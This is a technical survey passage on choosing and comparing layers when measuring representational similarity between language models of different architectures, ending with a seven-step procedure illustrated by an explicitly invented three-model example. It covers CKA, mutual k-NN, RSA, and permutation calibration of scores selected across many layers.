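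Mamba's final layer contains information that matches the transformers'. When Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps between the models at that layer, the maps involving Mamba were not the least accurate, and the best of all 20 maps, with an accuracy of 0.97, connected Mamba and SmolLM2. The raw comparison of neighbours had ranked Mamba last at the same layer. The architectures therefore differ at the final layer more in how they arrange information than in what information they contain.

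A larger study, *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026), supports this. It compared two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, with two state-space models of matching sizes, Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B. A single direction accounted for a very large share of the variance in the transformers, while the variance in the state-space models was spread much more evenly.

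To see whether the dominant direction carries meaning, the researchers trained probes to recover facts, such as a person's occupation, from Wikipedia sentences. Removing the strongest directions reduced the probes' accuracy by similar amounts in both architectures. The direction that makes transformers look so different therefore does not seem to hold an unusual amount of factual information, but it would still strongly affect CKA.

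Ben-Artzy and Schwartz corrected for this by whitening the vectors before calculating CKA. They computed the rescaling from 10,000 tokens of general web text and applied the same rescaling to smaller sets of sentences, each about a single relation, such as capitals. Whitening each set separately would have erased the structure they wanted to compare.

After this correction, CKA between the architectures was low on general text and much higher within single relations. This difference may partly reflect sample size, because CKA tends to rise when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions, and each relation probably supplied far fewer than 10,000 inputs. The nearest-neighbour results do not have this weakness. Mutual k-NN on 10,000 tokens was high between Pythia and Mamba at matching relative depths, and the neighbours changed from layer to layer in a similar order in both models.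 After about 4% of its training, Pythia already matched Mamba about as well as it did at the end.

Wolfram and Schein compared 24 models, including one state-space model, the 64-layer Falcon Mamba 7B. Every pair of models had a significant diagonal on web text, so matching layers by relative depth is at least roughly right despite this difference in architecture.

Comparisons using SAEs also show extensive similarity in the middle layers. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on Mamba and Pythia and correlated their features over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. It reports nearly identical geometry for 99.98% of the models' mid-layer representations. Lan and colleagues typically kept only about 20% of their feature pairs, so the two studies probably use very different standards for a match. A result from the middle layers also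 can't show whether the models' representations are still similar near the output.

Other measurements suggest that they agree less there. Hoang and colleagues measured how varied the token vectors of one text are at each layer, using a quantity called effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the matrix of token vectors, then

effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

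The effective rank is 4 for four equally long vectors at right angles and 1 for four identical vectors. It resembles prompt entropy but uses lengths instead of squared lengths, so a single long vector distorts it less. If one of the four perpendicular vectors becomes ten times as long, the effective rank drops to 2.2, but with squared lengths it would drop to 1.2.

Both architectures reached a similar peak in diversity, but the transformers kept an average of 87.3% of it at the final layer, compared with 55.2% for the state-space models. The gap was wider between Pythia-1.4B, which kept 93.3%, and Mamba-1.4B, which kept 35.4%. Training must be responsible for the difference, because the order reversed when the researchers replaced many of the models' weights with random ones. Exceptions included DeltaNet, a recurrent model that Hoang and colleagues group with the state-space models, which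 kept 93.1%, and the transformer Qwen2.5-32B, which kept 63.2%.

The late layers of state-space models may also have more influence on the output. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) found that in three Mamba models, a token's influence on later outputs was 6 to 11 times higher in late layers than in early ones. An anchor layer between 50% and 75% depth is therefore useful for finding what Mamba shares with transformers, but it would miss many of their differences.

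### Hybrid models and the 16-point grid

Hybrid models contain both attention layers and state-space layers, such as Mamba layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that in one hybrid, Jamba2, the strongest direction accounts for more of the variance after each attention layer, and its share then shrinks steadily over the Mamba layers until the next attention layer.

In most transformers, an anchor that is off by one or two layers probably matters little, but in a hybrid it could matter a great deal, because the layers just before and just after an attention layer can have quite different geometries. This would affect CKA and RSA the most. Anyone comparing a hybrid with another model should therefore report the anchor's position relative to the nearest attention layer as well as its percentage depth.

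Hybrids also vary too much to treat as one type. Hoang and colleagues found that six hybrids kept between 15.2% (Falcon-H1) and 82.9% (Qwen3.5-2B) of their token diversity at the final layer, a wider range than among either the transformers or the state-space models.

In *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025) compared models on a common scale of depth instead of using one anchor. The models were three transformers (Falcon3-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B), Mamba-1.4B and the hybrid Zamba2-1.2B. For each model, they interpolated between neighbouring layers to get representations at 16 evenly spaced relative depths. This gives about one point per layer for Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, but only about one for every three layers of Mamba, which has 48.

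They then calculated a version of CKA for each pair of models, using the text that eight people had read in a brain scanner. The transformer Falcon3 was the outlier, scoring between 0.63 and 0.79 with the other four models, whereas Mamba scored 0.97 with Zamba2 and 0.95 with Llama. Falcon3's scores also varied much more with the amount of preceding text the models received.

The middle layers predicted the readers' brain activity best in all five models whenever the input was longer than one word, and the architectures did not differ significantly. The middle layers' predictions also improved as the input grew longer, up to the maximum of 640 words. Proietti and colleagues suggest that middle layers are best at combining nearby words with more distant context.

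A common grid allows comparison between models with different numbers of layers, but it still assumes that layers at the same percentage of depth correspond. If Falcon3 went through the same stages as Llama at different depths, the grid would pair the wrong stages and the CKA score would drop. The published scores are averages over input lengths and do not show whether Falcon3 forms different representations from Llama or similar ones at different depths.

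### Encoders, embedding models and diffusion models

Transformers include encoders, which read a text in both directions, and decoders, which read from left to right. Developers can train either kind further to produce text embeddings. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) tracks how 31 models of these types represent the same texts from layer to layer, using 30 tasks from MTEB.

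At each layer, they found the directions along which the texts varied most, then measured how far this set of directions had moved since the previous layer. This gives a path through the model, and they located its sharpest turn. For three consecutive layers, let a be the distance from the first to the second, b from the second to the third, and c from the first to the third. The curvature at the middle one is

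κ = 4 × area of the triangle with sides a, b and c / (a × b × c)

If the path is straight, c equals a + b, so the triangle is flat and κ is 0. If all three distances are 1, κ is about 1.73.

They also measured how many nearest neighbours each layer shares with the next. A positive number in the last column below means neighbours are more stable in the last third of the model than in the first third.

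| Type of model | Number of models | Average depth of the sharpest turn | Late minus early stability of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders trained for embeddings | 13 | 56% | +0.015 |
| Decoders trained for embeddings | 12 | 89% | +0.144 |
| Ordinary decoders | 6 | 78% | +0.121 |

An anchor at 50% depth is close to the sharpest turn in a typical encoder, but well before it in a decoder. If the turn marked the same stage in both, 50% depth in an encoder would correspond to about 70% in an ordinary decoder. The study does not show that the turn marks the same stage, since a sharp turn means only that the main directions changed sharply. Still, the difference in where the turn occurs is a reason not to assume that the two midpoints correspond.

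Training decoders for embeddings may also move the turn later, from 78% to 89%. These figures come from different models rather than the same models before and after training, so other differences could contribute. Skean and colleagues found that training objectives also matter in image models. However, the mid-depth valley that Rizwan and colleagues described also appeared in an embedding model.

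Diffusion language models differ more fundamentally because they start from a sequence that is all or mostly noise and refine all of its positions together over several steps. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that in the diffusion model LLaDA-8B, a single coordinate stays extremely large for every token throughout the first half of the model. Several layers in that half produce almost identical representations. In Llama, by contrast, the largest coordinate changes at almost every layer.

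*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) also reports a lot of redundancy in the early layers of models trained with diffusion from the start, where the vectors of different tokens are very similar. These models are less biased towards recent tokens than ordinary language models are.

If the first half of LLaDA changes its representations so little, its midpoint may correspond to a much earlier point in a model like Llama. However, the large coordinate could make the change look smaller than it is, because it can make two layers look alike even if everything else has changed. Subtracting the average vector would help if the coordinate has nearly the same value for every text. Excluding the first token would not help, because the coordinate is large for every token. A researcher also has to choose which denoising step to take the representations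 from, because LLaDA processes the text anew at each step.

Depth is ambiguous in looped models, which run the same layers several times. A model that runs eight layers four times produces 32 residual stream states. Its midpoint could be the end of the second pass or the fourth layer of any pass.

### The same shape with different training

Models of the same shape can differ most in their middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* compares an English model from the Goldfish family with Pythia-160M, and a Chinese Goldfish model with a Chinese version of Pythia. All four have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Within each pair, the models share a language but differ in tokenizer, training data and training procedure.

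CKA was higher than the level for shuffled sentences at every layer in both pairs, so the models' representations were somewhat similar throughout. But the scores formed a U shape, high at the embedding and final layers and lowest in the middle. The paper suggests that the models form similar representations near the input and output but process the text differently in between.

When an English and a French Goldfish model received translations of the same sentences, CKA stayed about level across depth. The profile was different for the Goldfish and Pythia models, which share a language but were trained differently. Since the English and French models share a design and a training procedure, the middle layers seem more sensitive to how a model was trained than to which language it learned. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that middle layers are the most universal part of a model, although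 results from a handful of small models aren't enough to settle the question.

The dip in the middle layers could also come from how the layers are paired. The comparison appears to match layers with the same number, so if Pythia reaches some mid-depth stage two layers later than Goldfish, the score would dip there even though both models go through that stage. In a grid of scores for all layer pairs, the line of highest scores would then bend away from the main diagonal.

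Massive activations could also lower the middle layers' scores, particularly since CKA is sensitive to dominant directions. The pooling method reduces this risk by weighting each token by its position, which gives the first token very little weight. In a text of 10 tokens, the first has a weight of 1/55, instead of the 1/10 it would have in a plain average. But if its vector has length 1,000, it still contributes a vector of length 18 to the average, more than all the ordinary tokens together.

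The same paper used the final layer instead of a middle one to compare five models of about a billion parameters from different developers, each trained on a different language. The models have between 16 and 28 layers, and the paper says their scores at individual layers "are not directly comparable". At the final layer, CKA averaged 0.71 for matching sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones. The final layer is clearly defined in every model, but comparing only that layer cannot show whether the models also differ in their middle layers.

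### Before and after instruction tuning

An instruction-tuned model has the same layers as its base model and starts from the same weights, so there is little doubt about which layers correspond. Wolfram and Schein used mutual k-NN to compare every layer of the base Gemma-2-9B with every layer of its instruction-tuned version.

On web text, the two versions matched closely at corresponding layers throughout their depth. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, the early and middle layers still matched, but the later layers were much less similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning changes most, while early layers parse the input in much the same way with or without tuning. Alternatively, they say, the developer may have trained only the later layers.

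A middle anchor therefore helps to find what the two versions share, but it can miss what tuning changed. A researcher who compared them at 50% depth would find high agreement on both web text and instruction prompts, and might conclude that tuning had little effect. Moving the anchor to a later layer would not be enough if the inputs were still web text, because the difference appeared only when late layers were compared on instruction prompts.

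Middle layers do show some effects of tuning. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder at mid-depth on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found features specific to each. These were less than 1% of the crosscoder's features, so a measure that averages over whole texts could easily miss them. A search for individual features at mid-depth can therefore find effects of tuning even if the overall similarity score is high, but it may still miss the largest effects, which in Gemma appeared in later layers.

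The Gemma result also matters when researchers apply an SAE trained on one version of a model to the other version. Presa and de Oliveira, for example, applied an SAE trained on base Llama to the instruction-tuned model. If Llama behaves like Gemma, this is safer at the midpoint than at a late layer.

### Family, release date and number of layers

*What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) examines which differences between models matter most, using a method that shows what a model's distances between sentences depend on. The 2026 revision covers 43 models from 10 families, including transformers, state-space models and RWKV-7, a family of recurrent networks.

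The researchers used about 7,700 artificial sentences such as "The woman who sees the girl likes the queen". Each has 12 known features, including whether the subject is singular, which verb it uses, and where the relative clause is attached. For two sentences i and j, let f be the list of differences between their features, with a 0 where a grammatical feature is the same and a 1 where it differs. The method predicts the distance between the sentences' vectors as

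D̂(i, j) = √( fᵀ W f )

and learns the weights W that make the predicted distances rank the pairs as the model's real distances do. The importance of a feature is the amount by which this rank correlation drops when the researchers shuffle that feature. The 12 importances at a layer form what they call its linguistic signature.

These features explained the distances best in the middle layers, where the correlation between predicted and real distances reached 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.2 in the shallowest and deepest layers. The peak was usually at a similar relative depth across model sizes within a family, but its position differed between families. Matching layers by percentage depth should therefore work better for two Pythia models than for a Pythia and a Qwen model.

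Jalouzot and colleagues compared whole models using dynamic time warping, which can stretch parts of one sequence to fit another. Suppose the importance of a feature is 1, 3, 2 over the layers of one model and 1, 1, 3, 2 over the layers of another. Warping pairs the first layer of the first model with the first two of the second, and the total difference is 0. Pairing the first three layers by number gives a difference of 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Warping would count the two models that peak at 45% and 65% depth as nearly identical, so it is suitable for comparing what models represent but not the depth at which they represent it.

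Release date was the best predictor of how similar two models' signatures were, followed by model family. The number of parameters, the amount of training text and the number of layers mattered less, and the type of architecture mattered very little. The researchers treat release date as a stand-in for the many changes in design and training that newer models share, so this result can't be used to tell which of those changes is responsible for the similarity.

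This result suggests that a difference in layer count hinders a comparison less than a difference in family or generation does. It does not mean that the choice of anchor layer is unimportant, because warping had already removed most shifts in depth before the comparison.

The type of architecture can matter little, as one comparison shows. Researchers compared layer 14 of Pythia-6.9B with layers from other model families, searching only within the same eighth of each model's depth. The closest was a layer of Mamba-790M, and the most different was a layer of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen is a transformer like Pythia and much nearer to it in size. The type of relative clause strongly affected distances in the Pythia and Mamba layers but had little effect in the Qwen layer. Qwen might still have a matching layer outside the eighth that was searched.

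The sentences test only a narrow part of grammar, so two models with similar signatures could still differ in how they represent topics or facts. Within that limit, the study suggests checking the family and age of two models before trusting a shared anchor, even if both are transformers with the same number of layers.

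## Comparing several depths without inflating the score

Scoring every pair of layers and reporting the best score, as Huh and colleagues did, avoids relying on a single anchor layer that can be badly placed, but it also raises the score even when two models have nothing in common.

### How much a search adds by chance

Gröger and colleagues derived a limit on this increase. Take two unrelated models with L_A and L_B layers, so that a full search covers M = L_A × L_B pairs. Each pair's score varies by chance around an average μ, and σ describes how widely. The derivation assumes that high scores become rare at least as quickly as

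P(score ≥ μ + t) ≤ exp(−t² / 2σ²)

The probability that at least one of the M scores is this high is at most M times as large. That is true even when the scores are related to each other, as those of neighbouring layers are. For small t the limit exceeds 1 and so excludes nothing. It falls to 1 at t = σ√(2 ln M). Values of t up to that point add at most σ√(2 ln M) to the average maximum, and values beyond it add at most σ/√(2 ln M). Therefore

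average maximum ≤ μ + σ√(2 ln M) + σ/√(2 ln M)

The table applies this to a pair of small models, to Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B, and to Llama-3.1-70B with Mistral-7B. The last column uses an approximation for independent, normally distributed scores.

| Layers | Pairs (M) | Upper limit on the average rise | Approximate rise if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, fixed in advance | 1 | 0 | 0 |
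| 12 × 12 | 144 | 3.5σ | 2.5σ |
| 32 × 42 | 1,344 | 4.1σ | 3.2σ |
| 80 × 32 | 2,560 | 4.2σ | 3.4σ |

Most of the increase comes from searching 144 pairs instead of one. Searching 18 times as many pairs again adds less than one σ. The true increase is probably smaller than the values in the last column, because neighbouring layers give similar scores, so a search over them has fewer independent chances to find a high one.

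A layer fixed in advance has M = 1, so its score gets no such rise. This advantage of using an anchor applies at any depth, but a researcher loses it by trying several depths and reporting the one that worked.

A rise of 4σ matters more when fewer texts are used, because σ is larger. For mutual k-NN with k = 10 and 2,048 texts, σ is about 0.0005 if the texts behave independently. Searching 2,560 pairs then adds at most about 0.002, which is negligible next to a score of 0.3. With only 100 texts, σ is about 0.009 and the search could add almost 0.04.

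### Wide vectors and the chance level of each measure

Chance also affects a single pair of layers. CKA tends to be high when the vectors are long relative to the number of texts, because many small chance correlations between coordinates add up. Gröger and colleagues call this the width effect. For unrelated models whose d coordinates are independent and vary equally, the average CKA over n texts is roughly

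d / (n + d)

With 1,024 texts, the chance level is 0.43 for vectors of 768 numbers and 0.80 for vectors of 4,096. It is usually lower for real models because their vectors vary mostly along a few directions.

The effect also occurs when two models really are alike. Under the same assumptions, a pair with a true CKA of 0.25 would score about 0.57 at the smaller width and 0.85 at the larger one. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the vectors gain dimensions, however weak the true similarity is. Someone who compares increasingly large models from one family on the same texts could therefore see CKA rise even if the models are no more alike.

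The chance level of mutual k-NN, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. With ten neighbours and 2,048 texts, it is 10/2047, or about 0.005. RSA also stayed near zero for unrelated vectors in Gröger and colleagues' simulations. The selection effect still applies to both measures. With CKA, it adds to the width effect, because the search takes the maximum of scores that are already too high. Both effects tend to grow with model size, because larger models usually have more layers and longer vectors.

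### Shuffling the summary that is reported

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeat the analysis after shuffling which text in one model is paired with which text in the other. The shuffling leaves each text's vectors unchanged but removes any relationship between the models.

1. Compute the summary T that the paper will report, such as the highest score in the grid.
2. Shuffle the second model's texts, using the same new order at every layer, and compute the same summary again.
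3. Repeat this K times, put all K + 1 values in order, and find the threshold τ that marks the top 5%. With K = 200, this is the 191st of 201 values.
4. Rescale the original summary so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

T_cal = max( (T − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

If the highest CKA in a grid, T, is 0.86 and the threshold is 0.82, the calibrated score is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.22. The p-value is the share of all 201 values that are at least as high as T. It cannot be lower than 1/201 because T itself is counted.

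The second step has to repeat the whole search over layer pairs. Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with 2 to 128 layers. The highest raw CKA rose with the number of layers, and it still rose when they calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum. It stayed flat only when they calibrated the maximum itself. Using one shuffled order for all layers also matters, because separate shuffles would make the layers less alike than they are and so exaggerate how much the search can raise the score.

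The computation takes little time because a researcher can calculate each model's table of distances or inner products once, then reorder it for each shuffle. With 200 shuffles on an old graphics card, each pair of layers took 20 milliseconds for CKA and 52 for mutual k-NN. At that rate, the 2,560 layer pairs between Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B would take about one minute for CKA and just over two for mutual k-NN.

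The method assumes that the texts are interchangeable. If a set contains ten paragraphs from each of a hundred articles, both models will probably group paragraphs by article, so shuffling paragraphs individually destroys too much structure and makes the threshold too low. Shuffling within groups, or moving whole groups together, avoids this. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searched 32 layers of one language model for the layer that uses information about a person's demographic identity. Its 240 test items came from only 12 pairs, which the paper treats as a more serious problem than the number of layers searched. Reporting average effects without correcting for the search and the grouping would have produced three wrong locations.

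Shuffling also tests only whether two models' representations are related at all. Two models will pass easily if both sort texts by length, or by whether they end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wu and Khosla's invented words are a better guide to this problem, since they can be used to measure how similar the representations are when the input has no meaning.

### What survived calibration

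Gröger and colleagues applied the method to Huh and colleagues' evidence that more capable language models are more similar to image models. They compared 204 pairs of a language model and an image model on 1,024 captioned images, and took each pair's highest score across layers. The table shows how strongly the score correlates with the language model's capability. They calculated the Procrustes figures from only 48 pairs.

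| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytical correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend in shared neighbours remained almost unchanged, while the trends in the two measures of overall layout mostly disappeared. With both kinds of measure, all 204 pairs still scored above their shuffled versions at p < 0.05. So the models' overall layouts do have something in common, but there is little evidence that they are more alike in better language models.

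*Back into Plato's Cave* disputes that the surviving trend reflects fine detail. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 texts is about 1% of the set, so the nearest text available may share only a broad subject with the text being compared. When the set grew to 15 million, agreement on ten neighbours between a language model and an image model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set. On this view, both the result that survived calibration and the one that disappeared concern coarse structure.

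The same paper's results are more encouraging for comparisons between language models. OpenLlama-3B and OpenLlama-13B agreed on a text's single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, and this barely changed as the set grew from 1,024 texts to a million. Both models belong to the same family, so unrelated models may agree less. Every pair in Gröger and colleagues' table includes an image model, so the table does not show whether a trend in CKA between language models would disappear.

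### Choosing the layer on separate data

Another way to compare several layers without inflating the score is to choose the best layer on one part of the data and report its score on another, where a layer that scored highest by luck loses its advantage.

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) compared image models with people's judgments of which objects are alike. They chose each model's layer using 370 object concepts, then scored that layer on the other 1,484. Their confidence intervals come from resampling those 1,484 concepts with the layer held fixed, and they state that the intervals leave out any uncertainty from choosing the layer. If two layers were nearly tied, another sample of concepts might have led them to choose the other one, and the published interval would not reflect that.

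*Back into Plato's Cave* chose a pair of layers on 1,024 items and reused it on much larger sets. Agreement fell on the larger sets, which could have happened because the pair suited only the small set. To check this, the study searched for a pair again at each of six sizes from 1,024 to a million items, and agreement fell in the same way.

In *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026) used RSA to compare language models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters with brain scans of people thinking up unusual uses for objects. They scored each model at its best layer. Larger models matched the brain better, with a correlation of 0.55. But in their sample, models with more parameters also tended to have more layers, with a correlation of 0.94, so the larger models had more layers that could produce a high score.

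The researchers split the participants into five groups, chose each model's layer using four of them, and scored it on the fifth. They did this for each group in turn and repeated the procedure with 20 different splits. Scores fell by a median of 0.13, or about a third, with smaller falls in models with more layers. But the correlation with model size was 0.56, practically the same as before.

Selection had inflated the scores of the weakest models most, which slightly hid the effect of size. One would not expect this from the number of layers alone, but the limit derived above suggests why it happened. The main term, σ√(2 ln M), rises only from 2.4σ for a search over 20 layers to 3.0σ for one over 80. Differences between models in how clear their best layer is can easily outweigh that increase. Qwen2.5-72B had a clear peak, and its score fell only from 0.565 to 0.557, while Gemma-3-270M's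 fell from 0.278 to 0.011, so nearly all of its original score was luck.

The check held out participants but not objects. All participants responded to objects from the same list of 46, so a layer that happened to suit those words would keep its advantage with the held-out participants. Someone comparing two language models has no participants to hold out, and should instead choose the layers using some of the texts and compute the score on the rest.

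The depth of the best layer was also unstable. The best layer was most often 15% to 25% of the way through the model when Ismayilzada and colleagues used the last token, but in the last 15% when they averaged the tokens. Few models peaked near the middle with averaged tokens, and the depth of the peak did not predict how high it was.

### Choices that papers rarely report

Khaous and Wisniewski measured the effect of layer choice on the same scale as the effects of other decisions that a comparison requires but papers seldom mention. They looked for decisions that affect the compared systems unequally, because raising some scores more than others can reverse the ranking of the models, while raising every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

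The scale runs from 0%, the score of an untrained speech model, to 100%, a perfect match with the acoustics of vowels. Trained models scored 9.4 points higher than simple spectral features. Changing the vowel categories changed that lead by 10.7 points, and changing the minimum length for including a single vowel sound changed it by 8.6. Using a different distance measure changed it by 7.2, and using a fixed layer instead of the best one reduced it by 4.9. Summarising each vowel by a median instead of a mean changed it by 0.8. Only the intervals for the choice of categories and the choice of layer exclude zero, so the order of the rest is uncertain.

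The layer matters here because a trained model can be scored on the best of its many layers, while a spectral feature has only one version. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that selection accounts for 46% of the reported margin, and none of 32 paired comparisons survived when they matched relative depth instead. That may overstate the problem, since the fixed layer behind the 4.9-point figure was at 5% depth, and a layer so close to the input could simply be worse for the purpose. They use matched depth to estimate the size of the advantage and do not claim that matching removes the advantage.

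The models' rankings were more stable than their scores. The rankings correlated at 0.92 or more between the shortest and longest minimum length, and between two distance measures. With only five vowel categories, however, the rankings of the trained models and spectral features correlated at 0.31 between one choice of categories and another.

When a filter removed some categories more than others, the size of that imbalance did not predict how much the filter distorted the comparison. Across 15 languages, the correlation between the two was 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. Finding out whether a choice matters therefore requires changing it and running the comparison again.

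### A procedure, with an invented example

The seven steps below combine these corrections with the checks on depth. They follow one example, a comparison of three models called Ash (24 layers), Birch (32 layers) and Cedar (48 layers). The models and their results are invented.

The first step is to state the question, because "Are these models alike?" could mean that they agree at the same depth, that they agree over most of their depth, or that some layer of one resembles some layer of the other. Only the last meaning justifies reporting the highest score in a grid. The researcher in the example wants to know which two models arrange news articles most similarly over the middle half of their layers, so the summary will average scores from several depths. This step has failed if two summaries later disagree and there is no earlier record of which one answers the question.

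**2. Fixing the inputs and the pooling.** The researcher takes 2,048 texts, each from a different article to avoid groups of related texts, averages all token vectors except the first, and uses mutual k-NN with k = 10. The researcher then checks the result with a second sample of articles and a second pooling method. If either changes which models look most alike, the result depends on that sample or method and does not hold for the models in general. A strong correlation between distances and text length is another warning sign. In the example, new articles change no score by more than 0.01, and using the last token lowers every score by about the same amount.

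**3. Name the anchor and the reason for it beforehand.** The researcher chooses 50% depth, which means layers 12, 16 and 24, because it is far from both the tokenizer and the output. That reason would support 40% or 60% equally well, so the researcher notes that the exact midpoint is a convention. For the meaning of whole texts, 60% or 70% would have had somewhat better support. If moving the anchor by a layer or two changes the score a lot, that is a sign of a poorly placed anchor. Here, Ash and Cedar score 0.35 at their midpoints, but 0.40 if the researcher reads Cedar two layers earlier.

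The researcher adds two depths before the anchor and two after it, chosen in advance, and reports the results for all five.

| Depth | Layers in Ash, Birch, Cedar | Ash–Birch | Ash–Cedar | Birch–Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6, 8, 12 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 37.5% | 9, 12, 18 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 12, 16, 24 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 62.5% | 15, 20, 30 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 75% | 18, 24, 36 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
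| Average | | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Ash and Cedar are the most similar pair on average and at every depth except the midpoint, where Ash and Birch are most similar. When an anchor's scores differ clearly from those at the surrounding depths, as they do here for both pairs that include Cedar, it is a sign that the anchor does not represent the middle of the model. If the researcher had stopped at step 3, they would have published Ash and Birch as the most similar pair.

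**5. Inspecting the grid.** The full grid can show why the midpoint is different. A bend in the diagonal of high scores means the models reach similar representations at different depths. If there is no diagonal, as with Wolfram and Schein's random strings, comparing layers at equal depth has no clear meaning. In the example, the diagonal bends around the middle of Cedar. Among Cedar's layers, layer 20, at 42% depth, is the most similar to both layer 12 of Ash, with a score of 0.43, and layer 16 of Birch, with a score of 0.34. The midpoints of Ash and Birch match each other, so the low scores at 50% come from comparing Cedar at the wrong layer.

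Those three scores are each the highest of many, so the researcher chooses the matching layers again on half of the articles and scores them on the other half. Setting k = 5 keeps the neighbourhoods the same share of the texts. Ash and Cedar now score 0.42, Ash and Birch 0.39, and Birch and Cedar 0.33. A large fall would have meant the matches were mostly luck.

**6. Calibrate.** The researcher shuffles the articles 200 times and recalculates the five-depth average each time. The threshold is about 0.006, far below all three averages. The threshold for the highest score in a full grid would be about 0.007, because that score is selected from the whole grid. With CKA, the thresholds could be much higher and could differ between pairs of different widths, so calibration might change the order of the pairs as well as their scores.

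A comparison fails when the real score does not exceed the shuffled ones, which can happen even when the real score looks high. Cárdenas Piepereit ran a control using expressions with different words but nearly the same meaning, and at layer 8 of the model Phi-3 the similarity was 0.689, below the baseline of 0.805. He also corrected for the number of tests he ran. The researcher with three pairs of models should do the same, since each additional test is another chance of a false positive.

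**7. The researcher tests whether the ranking of the pairs changes.** Calibration shows that each pair is more alike than chance, but not that one pair is more alike than another. To test the ranking, the researcher draws a random half of the articles 1,000 times, again with k = 5, and ranks the three pairs each time. The five-depth average puts Ash and Cedar first in 98% of the draws, and the midpoint puts Ash and Birch first in 95%. If the order had changed in a third of the draws, the researcher should have reported a tie.

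Here both rankings are stable, so more articles would not make them agree. The question in step 1 was about the middle half of the layers, so the answer is Ash and Cedar. The researcher should still publish the midpoint scores and the finding that Cedar reaches the matching representation at 42% depth, because someone who compares the same three models only at their midpoints will get the other ranking.
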